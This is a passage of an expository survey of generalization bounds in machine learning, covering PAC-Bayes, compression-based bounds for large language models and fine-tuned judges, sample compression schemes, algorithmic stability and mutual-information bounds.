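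A learner that has seen both numbers can place the cut correctly, but a posterior concentrated on that cut has a KL divergence of at least ln(k − 1) from the prior. For 64-bit inputs, this minimum is about 44 nats, and with 20 examples the square-root bound is above 100%. If inputs can have arbitrary precision, the KL divergence has no upper limit.

A direct argument bounds the error using the same 20 examples, no matter how finely the inputs are spaced. Suppose the learner cuts at the smallest example labelled 1. It then errs only on inputs between the true cut and that example. If the probability of such inputs exceeds ε, all n examples must have missed a region of probability ε next to the true cut, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. With 20 examples, the true error is therefore at most 14%, with 95% confidence.

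This version depends on choosing the source after the prior. The PAC-Bayes theorem also allows a prior tailored to the source, as long as it does not depend on the sample, and such a prior could put all its weight on the correct cut. Livni and Moran proved that even such priors are not enough. For every learning algorithm, there is a source that some threshold labels perfectly but on which, with at least a fixed probability, the algorithm either does little better than guessing or produces a posterior far from every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the source. The result also covers algorithms that output functions other than thresholds. The proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any sufficiently large structure contains regular patterns, to locate a large set of inputs on which the algorithm behaves regularly enough to analyse.

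The practical effect is small. Their lower limit on the KL divergence grows more slowly than a logarithm applied to k any fixed number of times. Even in the simple version, a divergence of 44 nats matters little with several thousand examples. A prior trained on half the sample also avoids the problem, because the learner can find a good cut with one half and test it on the other.

VC theory and PAC-Bayes each give guarantees that the other does not. Thresholds are learnable because their VC dimension is finite, but PAC-Bayes with a sample-independent prior cannot be used to prove this. For Dziugaite and Roy's network, PAC-Bayes bounds the error at 16.1%, while the VC bound is vacuous.

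## Description-length bounds for large language models

A generalization bound can depend on the number of bits needed to describe a trained model instead of on the size of its model class. Such bounds now limit the loss of language models with up to 70 billion weights to well below that of random guessing. Most of them apply to a compressed version of the model, and the generalization gap they allow is still much larger than the real one.

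### Sharing out the failure probability

The finite-class bound gives every hypothesis an equal share of the failure probability δ, which is impossible if there are infinitely many hypotheses. But the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, choose a prior P that gives each hypothesis in a countable class a probability, with a total of at most 1, and allow hypothesis h to fail with probability δ · P(h). If the loss varies over a range of width Δ, Hoeffding's inequality says that the gap for h exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). Setting this equal to δ · P(h) and solving for ε gives

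gap ≤ Δ · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The shares add up to at most δ, so by the union bound this holds for every hypothesis at once. A learner can choose any hypothesis after seeing the data, but the bound is tighter for those with a high prior probability.

A code for files supplies such a prior. Suppose each hypothesis has its own string of bits and no string is the beginning of another. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and writes down the results as bits, the chance that they begin with a particular string of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). At most one hypothesis's string can match, so these chances add up to at most 1. With P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), the bound becomes

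gap ≤ Δ · √((ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where ℓ is the description length of h. This is the special case of PAC-Bayes in which the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, so the guarantee covers a single fixed network without noise in its weights.

The description has to be very short. A 10-percentage-point gap in error rate allows about one bit of description for every 35 training examples, or 4.3 kilobytes for ImageNet's 1.2 million images. A gap of 50 points allows 108 kilobytes.

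### Why a large model can have a short description

An untrained network with a billion random weights has a very short description: the architecture, the program that generates the weights, and the seed of the random number generator. Anything chosen independently of the data can be built into the code without lengthening the description, so the description only needs to record what training changed. This record can be approximate, because rounding each weight from 16 or 32 bits to 3 or 4 often hardly affects the predictions. Engineers can also restrict training to changes determined by a short list of numbers.

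Fewer than 2^ℓ networks have descriptions shorter than ℓ bits, so no code can give every network a short description. There are about 2^166,000 ways to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with ten categories. If the labels are random, a network that fits them all will almost certainly need a description of about 166,000 bits, which gives a bound of 107 percentage points on the gap between training and test error. On the true labels, the same architecture may reach zero training error with a much shorter description, so the bound can be lower than it is for random labels.

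### The first bounds for ImageNet and for language models

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed a MobileNet, a small image classifier, by removing some of its weights and rounding the rest. They obtained an upper bound of 96.5% on its ImageNet error rate, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 categories. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained networks in a random subspace. They added to the random initial weights the product of a fixed random matrix and a short list of trainable numbers, so they only had to describe the list. Their error bounds were 93.5% for ImageNet and 58.2% for CIFAR-10.

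Language models raise two further problems. The words in a document depend on one another, so they are not independent examples. The usual loss is also unbounded. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it becomes infinite if p is zero. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, first released in December 2023, treated whole documents as the independent examples. To limit the loss, they used prediction smoothing, which replaces the model's prediction p with

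(1 − α) · p + α/V

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. No token's probability can then fall below α/V. With α = 0.1, the loss is at most 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds no more than 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A larger α narrows the range of the loss but makes the predictions worse.

Treating each document as one example makes n small. The training set, OpenWebText, has 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so Lotfi and colleagues had to compress the model very heavily. They wrote the change to each selected weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), used a fixed random projection to generate the entries of those thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, and rounded the numbers in the list.

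The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, the first non-vacuous one for a language model. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for an ordinarily trained model. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 and 20 equally likely tokens, respectively. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits per token, far above the loss from random guessing.

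Larger models of up to 849 million weights, trained on the same data, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than for the smallest model. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, as expected if they reflect structure in the text.

### Tokens as examples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound that counts tokens instead of documents. For a model fixed in advance, it compares the loss on each token of the training text with the model's average loss over all tokens that could have appeared there, weighted by their true probabilities given the preceding text. The expected difference, given that text, is zero, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to martingales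 without requiring the differences to be independent. The prior-weighted union bound then works as before, with n equal to the number of tokens. OpenWebText has about 1,100 times as many tokens as documents, so the bound on the gap is about 33 times smaller for the same description.

The theorem bounds the average loss if each next token in the training text were redrawn from the source while the text before it stayed the same, but it doesn't bound the loss on new documents. If a training text begins a sentence with "Yesterday the", many words could follow, and a model that has only memorised the actual next word will do badly on a redrawn one. In the middle of a famous quotation, there is only one likely continuation, so memorising it is enough. Lotfi and colleagues used a language model to estimate how uncertain the next token is in real training contexts, and found that it is highly uncertain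 at many positions, especially at the beginning of a text.

They also estimated the redrawn-token loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support for the measure, because there are only four GPT-2 sizes and almost any measure of quality improves with size. The guarantee fits antibody design more naturally, because biologists start from known sequences and use a model to choose which amino acid to change. The best bound for antibodies was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

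The larger n made heavy compression unnecessary, and rounding the weights of an ordinary pretrained GPT-2 small gave a bound of 7.61 bits. Simple word statistics cannot explain this result, since the best bound for a Markov chain, which uses a table to predict each token from the last few, was 10.5 bits. Chains with longer memories had worse bounds because their tables take so many bits to describe.

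Lotfi and colleagues evaluated published versions of the LLaMA2 models, with 2 bits per weight, on a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound (bits per token) | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write fluent text, and people use them in practice. The bound gets worse with model size, even though the larger models have lower training losses. With α = 0.1, the loss range is about 18 bits, and 2 bits per weight adds roughly 1.1 bits to the bound for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

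### The terms in a bound for compute-optimal models

A model trained on about 20 tokens per weight makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a tighter token-level bound and applied it to models trained in this way. They measure loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For a model with W weights, b bits per weight and n training tokens, the central quantity is the description length per token,

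C = (W · b · ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ))/n

The term with |K|, the size of a grid of values used in the proof, is negligible. With high probability, the redrawn-token loss of the smoothed, rounded model is at most

training loss + C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Here the training loss is that of the original model, and the quantisation gap is how much rounding the weights increases that loss. The term √(2C) is the penalty for smoothing when α is about as large as C.

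The new bound improves on the earlier one by changing how C enters the largest term. Azuma's inequality allows for losses that jump across their whole range at every token, which produces a term of order √C · ln V. Finzi and colleagues proved a version of Freedman's inequality, which gives a tighter limit when the losses stay close to their expected values. The expected losses under the true source are unknown, so at each position they use the expected loss under the model's own predicted distribution. Σ measures how far the actual losses are from these values. In the resulting bound, √C is multiplied only by Σ, which is small, and ln V is multiplied by C, which is much smaller than √C.

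For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is about 0.10, which the paper rounds up to 1/9.

| Term | Contribution (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| C · ln V | 1.22 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 |
| Loss variation, Σ · √C | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss in such a case is around 2 nats, so the guaranteed limit is about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, while the training loss is equivalent to choosing among 7. With the same description length and α = 0.1, Azuma's inequality would allow a gap of about 3 nats instead of 1.8. Both bounds are very loose, because the real gap is tiny when a model sees most of its training text only once.

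Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights and whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and left out the largest model because the rounding failed for it. The bound improved with model size. Part of the improvement came from the falling training loss, and part from the loss variation and the quantisation gap, which together contributed less than a nat. The two largest terms did not shrink, because C is constant when the bits per weight and the tokens per weight are fixed.

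For the gap to vanish as models grow, the description length must grow more slowly than the number of weights. Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the training curve, using the area between the curve and its final level to estimate how much information the model has absorbed from the data. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, and they extrapolate that it falls below 4 bits per weight for models above about 20 billion weights. But the bound requires an actual code for the model, and this estimate is the difference between two code lengths. No known procedure can rebuild the model from a file of that size.

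### Requential coding

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues constructed such a code in *Requential Coding* (2026). They point out that a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples must have a short description, even though its weights show no obvious pattern that a file compressor could use. The natural description is a record of its training. An older method, prequential coding, describes a model by compressing its training data so that a receiver can repeat the training, but this also records every unpredictable detail of the text. For models with 100 million weights, the files were larger than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

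Requential coding avoids this by training on text that the model itself generates. It uses two models, a student, which is the one to be described, and a teacher, which trains on real data. The sender and the receiver of the description both have the untrained student, the training program and the seed of a random number generator. Each training step then works like this:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using the shared random numbers.
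2. The teacher selects one of them, by a rule that makes the selected batch look like a random draw from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The sender records only the number of the selected batch.
4. The student trains on this batch, and the process repeats.

The receiver generates the selected batches from their numbers and trains an identical student, without needing the teacher or the real data.

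If the teacher assigns a batch eight times the probability that the student does, the student typically has to generate about eight candidates before one like it is accepted, and recording a number of that size takes about three bits. The average number of bits per step is therefore close to the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, plus a small overhead. If the two models agree, almost any candidate is accepted and the step takes very few bits, however unpredictable the text is.

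To keep the description length low, Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student and average out the noise in its training. They also reset the teacher to a copy of the student from time to time and train it on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. This usually leaves the teacher closer to the student than it was before the reset.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the description length is around 1 bit per weight. In the formula of Finzi and colleagues, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and Σ of about 0.1, this reduces the gap from 1.8 nats to about 0.7. For all but the smallest models, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of W, up to about a billion weights, so the certified gap shrank too. If the trend continues, the gap will approach zero. The bounds were tighter than those Qiu and colleagues calculated for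 4 bits per weight, even though Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding to 4 bits did no damage.

The same trend held with a fixed amount of data. On 2 billion characters of web text, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, because they learn more from each batch.

The code length also varies sensibly with the data. The student's description was very short after training on 5 billion tokens of random strings or of one repeated string, longer after training on images, and longest after training on text. When Qiu and colleagues trained for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the description grew faster, and the bound was best after about one pass.

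The guarantee covers only the student, which has learned entirely from self-generated text and is slightly worse than its teacher. A developer who wants a certificate for an existing model would have to train a student to imitate it and then deploy the student. The description also never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets what it learned.

Nobody has written out these files in full. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about 26,000 bits to encode, and finding the right candidate would mean searching through roughly 2^26,000 of them. The theorem requires only that a code exist, so Qiu and colleagues skip the search. They draw each batch directly from the teacher and calculate how long its number would be. They show that the actual length would very probably be within about 1% of the calculated one.

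### Fine-tuned models, judges and prompts

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to a task instead of training a new one. If the pretrained model is fixed before anyone sees the task's data, it can be part of the coding scheme, and the description only needs to include the adaptation.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for models that learn from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. For each task, they trained a teacher with a large adaptation by reinforcement learning, then trained a student with a very small adaptation to imitate it. The student's adaptation has 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. Describing it takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is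 less than a kilobyte.

A language model picks its tokens at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The bound needs an outcome that depends only on the model and the example, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the example. Adding suitable random noise to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, and the answer then depends only on the model, the question and the noise.

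The experiments covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training examples per task. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. For mathematics, a 7,726-bit description and 456,285 training problems account for about 8 points of the gap between the student's guaranteed and measured accuracy. A held-out test on 4,096 problems would have needed a margin of only about 2 points.

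*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies the method, with even shorter descriptions, to language models that decide whether another model's responses are safe. In the smallest version for a judge with 8 billion weights, the adaptation consists of one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a 16-bit scale shared by all layers, 80 bits in total. The table shows the ranges over five judges, with 95% confidence.

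| Dataset | Training examples | Test error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% |

Standard LoRA adaptations, with descriptions of up to 28 million bits, gave vacuous bounds in every case, including on BeaverTails. The bound depended more on the length of the adaptation's description than on the size of the judge. The compact judges had error rates 2 to 7 percentage points higher than standard LoRA on BeaverTails.

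For a dataset as small as Egida, a held-out test still gives a tighter bound. Setting aside 200 of the 792 examples would guarantee that a judge's true error rate is within about 9 percentage points of its error rate on those 200, whereas the table's gaps for Egida are around 20 points. Lamb and colleagues reply that safety labels are scarce, so training on all of them is useful, and that a test score does not show which properties of a model help it generalise.

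For both kinds of fine-tuning, the guarantee holds only if the original model did not learn from the examples used to calculate the bound. This is hard to check, because the datasets are public and so may be in the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. The guarantee also fails if the questions change or, for a judge, if the model it monitors changes.

A prompt can also be the hypothesis. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that makes a language model recognise hate speech. As the prior, they used the probability that a second language model assigned to the prompt's text, and they told this model the task to make sensible prompts more probable. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with a description length of about 25 bits. With at most 160 examples, it had a certified error of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%.

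### Does a short description explain generalisation?

In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-authored most of the work on language models described above, argues that this framework already explains three supposed puzzles of deep learning: double descent, the ability of networks to fit noise and still predict well, and the success of models with far more weights than examples.

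Wilson argues that a learner should have a very flexible class of functions and a mild preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. For example, it could fit a high-degree polynomial with a larger penalty on higher powers. The learner finds a simple curve if one fits the data, but if the data are noise, it uses the high powers to fit them. This approach is not specific to neural networks. The countable-class bound reflects the same idea, because it depends on the training error and the description length of the chosen function, not on how many other functions the class contains. Wilson does think deep learning is distinctive in other ways, such as its ability to learn useful representations of data.

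This resolves the apparent contradiction in the random-label experiments, because a network that can fit any labels may have a good guarantee on one dataset and a vacuous one on another. The bounds for language models also support the argument, since they show that some very large models have short descriptions relative to their training data.

Although a short description shows that training found a simple function, it does not explain why. An architecture can represent many functions that fit the training data, and most of them have long descriptions. Finzi and colleagues write that their own argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". They infer the low complexity from the shape of the training curve, which itself has no accepted explanation. In their first paper on language models, Lotfi and colleagues likewise say that it is unclear how larger models become more compressible.

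Requential coding gives short descriptions because the receiver runs gradient descent, so a model counts as "simple" if gradient descent reaches it with little guidance from the teacher. The code is valid because the sender and receiver can agree on the training program in advance. But it relies on gradient descent learning real text efficiently, which is much of what needed explaining.

Wilson suggests that the geometry of large networks is part of the answer. Simple functions tend to lie in flat regions of the loss. In a network with more weights, these regions take up a larger share of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end up in one. If so, almost any reasonable training method should find simple functions, and gradient descent would need no special bias towards them. The bounds for language models cannot test this, because they use the final model's description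 length and would be the same however training found it.

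## Sample compression, stability and information bounds

If a learning algorithm's output depends on only a few of its training examples, or hardly changes when another example replaces one of them, its generalisation gap cannot be large. Bounds based on this idea depend on how the algorithm uses its sample rather than how many functions the class contains. They are often tight for simple learners, but for deep networks they are mostly vacuous or need the same data as an ordinary test.

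### Learning from a few examples

Suppose a learner sees 1,000 points in the plane, labelled 1 inside some unknown axis-parallel rectangle and 0 outside it. The learner outputs the smallest axis-parallel rectangle containing all the points labelled 1. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it labels every training point correctly. Four points determine it: the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest of those labelled 1. The other 996 are almost a test set, except that the learner also used them to select the four.

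Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth generalised this example in 1986. In a sample compression scheme of size k, a compressor keeps at most k of the training examples, and a reconstructor uses only these to produce a function that labels the whole training sample correctly. The compressor may also pass on a small number b of extra bits.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the proof that such a learner generalises. Fix k positions in the sample before seeing any data, such as the 3rd, 58th, 411th and 902nd. The function reconstructed from the examples in these positions is independent of the other n − k examples. If its true error is above ε, it labels all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). The compressor can choose any positions and any extra bits, so a union bound over all its choices gives

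P(true error > ε) ≤ 2^b · (C(n,0)(1 − ε)^n + ... + C(n,k)(1 − ε)^(n−k))

There are about 41 billion ways to choose four points out of 1,000, so with 95% confidence the rectangle's true error is at most 2.7%. The sample-size formula of Blumer and colleagues, which uses the rectangles' VC dimension of 4, gives a bound of only 19%. For a rectangle fixed in advance that made no mistakes on 1,000 examples, the bound would be 0.3%.

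The rectangle learner is also stable, meaning that deleting any of the 996 other points leaves its output unchanged, and this improves the bound. If the sample is divided into eight equal blocks, the four retained points lie in at most four of them. The learner would therefore have produced the same rectangle from some four blocks alone, so the other four serve as a test set of 500 points. There are only 70 ways to choose four blocks out of eight, so the limit falls to 1.4%. In general, stable schemes need only order k/ε examples, without a factor of log(1/ε).

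Compression also works well for linear classifiers with a margin. The Perceptron changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example, by adding or subtracting that example. If all inputs have length 1 and some boundary through the origin separates the classes and is at least 0.2 away from every input, the Perceptron makes at most 25 mistakes before it fits the whole sample. Its final weights therefore depend on at most 25 examples. For 10,000 examples, the compression argument limits its true error to 1.7% in any number of dimensions, whereas the Rademacher bound for the same margin was 14%. The improvement is possible because the training error is zero.

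A neural network trained in the usual way depends on all its training examples. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) therefore trains networks with Pick-To-Learn. This method starts with a small training set, repeatedly adds the example on which the current model does worst, and stops when the model handles all the remaining examples well enough. If a network needed 1,000 of 50,000 examples to classify the rest correctly, its true error would be at most 9.5%. If it needed 10,000, the bound would be 46%.

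### The sample compression conjecture

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995, Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that order d examples are always enough. Warmuth later offered $600 for a solution, according to *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs* (Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues, 2026). The size must be at least order d in general, because d shattered points have 2^d labellings and a smaller scheme has too few possible compressed outputs to distinguish them all.

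Schemes of size d exist for many special classes. For general classes, researchers first found schemes that retain order d log n examples, a number that grows with the sample size n. In 2016, Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved the first bound that depends only on d. Their reconstructor takes a majority vote over a short list of functions from the class. The length of the list depends on the dual VC dimension, the largest number of functions for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. The dual dimension can be exponential in d, and so can the size of the scheme.

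*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the exponential bound to order d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits. Cogentic, a system that coordinates several AI agents, found the proof autonomously while running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. It was prompted to resolve the conjecture and given no hints. It first found a scheme of size about d¹⁶, then improved this to about d⁶, d³ and finally the published bound, at a total cost of about $344. Cai, Gupta and their coauthors, who include Moran and Warmuth, then simplified the proof.

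The new scheme also reconstructs a weighted vote, but it needs less information to describe the voters. The compressor and reconstructor use the same fixed order of all the functions in the class. The compressor sends some training inputs without their labels. For each labelling that the class can produce on these inputs, both select the first function in the order that produces it. These functions form the pool of voters, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, p inputs give at most (p + 1)^d of them.

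A second, smaller group of examples, sent with their labels, determines the weights. Suppose the pool can be weighted so that, for every training example, the functions that mislabel it have at most a quarter of the weight. The compressor starts with equal weights, finds the training example whose mislabelling functions have the most total weight, shifts weight towards the functions that label it correctly, and repeats. After on the order of d log d rounds, a vote using the average of these weightings labels the whole sample correctly. The reconstructor can repeat the calculation from the examples chosen in these rounds.

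The hardest part is to find unlabelled inputs whose pool has such a weighting. The compressor begins with the whole class as a single group and all the weight on one function that fits the sample. That function may come late in the order, in which case it is not in the pool. Each round has two steps:

1. Within each group, the compressor shifts weight towards functions that come earlier in the order, as far as a small allowance for errors permits.
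2. It adds inputs that split the groups into smaller ones.

After each round, either the first functions of the groups hold at least a quarter of the total weight and the search ends, or the entropy of the weight across groups has risen by more than 1/128 of a bit. With p inputs, this entropy cannot exceed d · log₂(p + 1), so the search ends after order d log d rounds. Each round adds order d log d inputs, apart from a possible larger batch at the end, and the total number of inputs is of order d² log² d.

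The linear conjecture remains open. The theorem limits the size of the compressed sample but not the time needed to compress it or to reconstruct the function. Its constants are so large that even for d = 1 the proof allows more than two billion retained examples, although thresholds on a line need only one. The result doesn't improve the guarantees for large networks either, because when the VC dimension d exceeds the sample size n, a limit of d² examples is larger than the whole sample.

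A compression scheme is proper if its reconstructor always returns a function in the class. A weighted vote over such functions usually lies outside the class. In November 2026, Chernikov proved in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that every class of dimension d has a proper scheme with total size exponential in d. The link between learning and compression is weaker when there are infinitely many possible labels. Cai and colleagues cite Chirag Pabbaraju's proof that some learnable classes of this kind have no compression scheme of bounded size.

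### Stability

A learner that depends on every example can also generalise, as long as no single example matters much. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for any training sample, replacing one example changes its loss on any input by at most β. For a randomised algorithm, β limits the change in loss averaged over its random choices.

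*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that the expected gap is at most β. The proof compares a model trained on a sample that includes the example z with a second model trained on the same sample, but with z replaced by a fresh example z′. The first model's loss on z′ is a loss on new data. By symmetry, the second model's loss on z′ has the same average as the first model's training loss on z. The two training samples differ in one example, so the models' losses on z′ differ by at most β.

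Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a bound that holds with high probability. For a deterministic algorithm and a loss between 0 and 1, it limits the gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

β + (2nβ + 1) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The second term is useful only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.002, the expected gap is at most 0.2 percentage points, but the limit that holds with 95% probability is 50 points. Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák later removed most of this difference.

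These bounds need a loss that varies smoothly, such as the squared error. A deterministic classifier's error on a given input is 0 or 1, so if replacing one training example can flip even one prediction, β is 1.

Hardt and colleagues applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent. They compare two training runs that use the same random order on samples differing in one example, and track how far apart the weights move. Let G be the largest possible slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and K the largest rate at which that slope can change. At a given step, the runs use different examples with probability 1/n, which adds at most 2aG to the distance, where a is the step size. Otherwise both take a step on the same example. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and the step size is at most 2/K, such a step never moves them further apart. The result is

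β ≤ (2G²/n) · (sum of all step sizes)

For constant steps, this equals 2G²a times the number of passes over the data. With G = 1, a = 0.01 and ten passes, β is at most 0.2, and more data lowers this limit only if the steps get smaller. If the loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount μ everywhere, as it does with weight decay on a convex loss, steps on shared examples pull the two runs together. Then β is at most 2G²/(μn), however long training lasts.

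### Why the assumptions fail for deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so each step can multiply the distance between the two runs by up to 1 + aK, even when both use the same example. With a step size of 0.1 and K = 100, this factor is 11, and the bound is useless after a few steps. Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by letting the step size fall at least as fast as c/t, where c is a constant and t is the step number. Their bound on β then grows like t^(Kc/(Kc+1))/n.

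For n = 50,000, G = 1, K = 100 and c = 0.1, their full formula gives 0.36 after one pass over the data and about 23 after 100 passes, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Even these values hold only for very little training, because the step sizes over the 5 million steps in 100 passes add up to only 1.6, the same total as 16 steps of size 0.1.

Real networks usually have no finite G or K either. The slope with respect to one layer's weights is proportional to the weights of the other layers, so it has no upper limit unless the weights do. In a ReLU network, the slope also jumps whenever a unit switches on. Litman and Guo also object that stability bounds need constants that hold for all possible weights, which are not available for such losses. But Hardt and colleagues show that several common practices improve the bound, including weight decay, which reduces the effective K, and gradient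 clipping, which limits G by capping the size of each update.

Better constants cannot make uniform stability bounds useful for the networks in the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all training samples, including randomly labelled ones, so β must be around 0.9 or more for these networks, even when they train on the true labels. A useful stability bound for them would have to measure stability on the actual data.

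### Mutual information

Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky (2017), extending work by Daniel Russo and James Zou, based a bound on how much information the trained model contains about its training sample. The mutual information, I, is the average KL divergence from the overall distribution of outputs, taken over all possible samples, to the distribution of outputs for one particular sample. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data. In PAC-Bayes terms, it is the lowest average KL divergence that any fixed prior can achieve. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, state the bound for a loss between 0 and 1:

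expected gap ≤ √(I/(2n))

For a finite class, the mutual information I between the sample and the output is at most ln|H|, so the result resembles the finite-class bound. But for continuous data, I is often infinite. An algorithm that outputs the average of its training inputs generalises well, but its output is a real number with infinitely many digits, all determined by the sample. The natural learner for thresholds has the same problem, even though thresholds have VC dimension 1.

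Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, solved this with a version of the ghost sample. Draw 2n examples, arrange them in n pairs, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the amount of information that the trained model gives about the coin tosses to somebody who already knows all 2n examples. There are only n tosses, so the CMI is at most n bits, or n · ln 2 nats. A model that contains an exact copy of one training example gives away a single bit, because the only open question is which member of the pair it was trained on. For a loss between 0 and 1,

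expected gap ≤ √(2 · CMI/n)

with the CMI in nats. If the model gives away every toss, the bound is 118 percentage points. Lu and colleagues call CMI bounds "always non-vacuous", but this one falls below 100% only when the CMI is less than n/2 nats.

### Links to VC dimension, compression and privacy

Once the 2n examples are known, a class of dimension d can label them in only about (2n)^d ways. Steinke and Zakynthinou used this to prove that every such class has a learner that minimises the training error and whose CMI is at most d · ln n + 2. For half-spaces in 10 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the CMI bound is 103 nats, so the expected gap is at most 14 percentage points. If the training error is zero, another version of their bound limits the expected true error to 3 · CMI/n, which is 3.1% here.

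Not every learner that minimises the training error has a low CMI. If several functions fit equally well, a poorly designed algorithm could choose among them in a way that encodes the training sample. The factor ln n is not always necessary, but *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, 2021) showed that learners restricted to functions in the class cannot, in general, avoid some growth in CMI.

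A compression scheme of size k without extra bits has a CMI of at most k · ln(2n), and Haghifam lowered this to order k for stable schemes. Differential privacy, a strict form of stability used to protect personal data, also limits CMI. Training is p-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^p. The CMI is then at most p²n/2, so the expected gap is at most p. For p = 0.1, the expected gap is at most 10 percentage points even on random labels, so a network trained this way cannot memorise them.

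All these bounds limit the average generalization gap over many training runs. An algorithm that overfits completely in 1% of runs and ignores its data in the rest has a CMI of about 1% of the maximum, so a low CMI cannot rule out severe overfitting in a small fraction of runs.

### Values for real networks

Unlike uniform stability, CMI can depend on the data distribution, so the random-label experiments do not rule it out. But the CMI of a network's weights is usually too high to be useful. If training uses a fixed random seed, someone who knows all 2n examples could, in principle, train on each of the 2^n possible samples and see which one reproduces the weights. If every sample leads to different weights, the CMI is at its maximum and the bound is vacuous.

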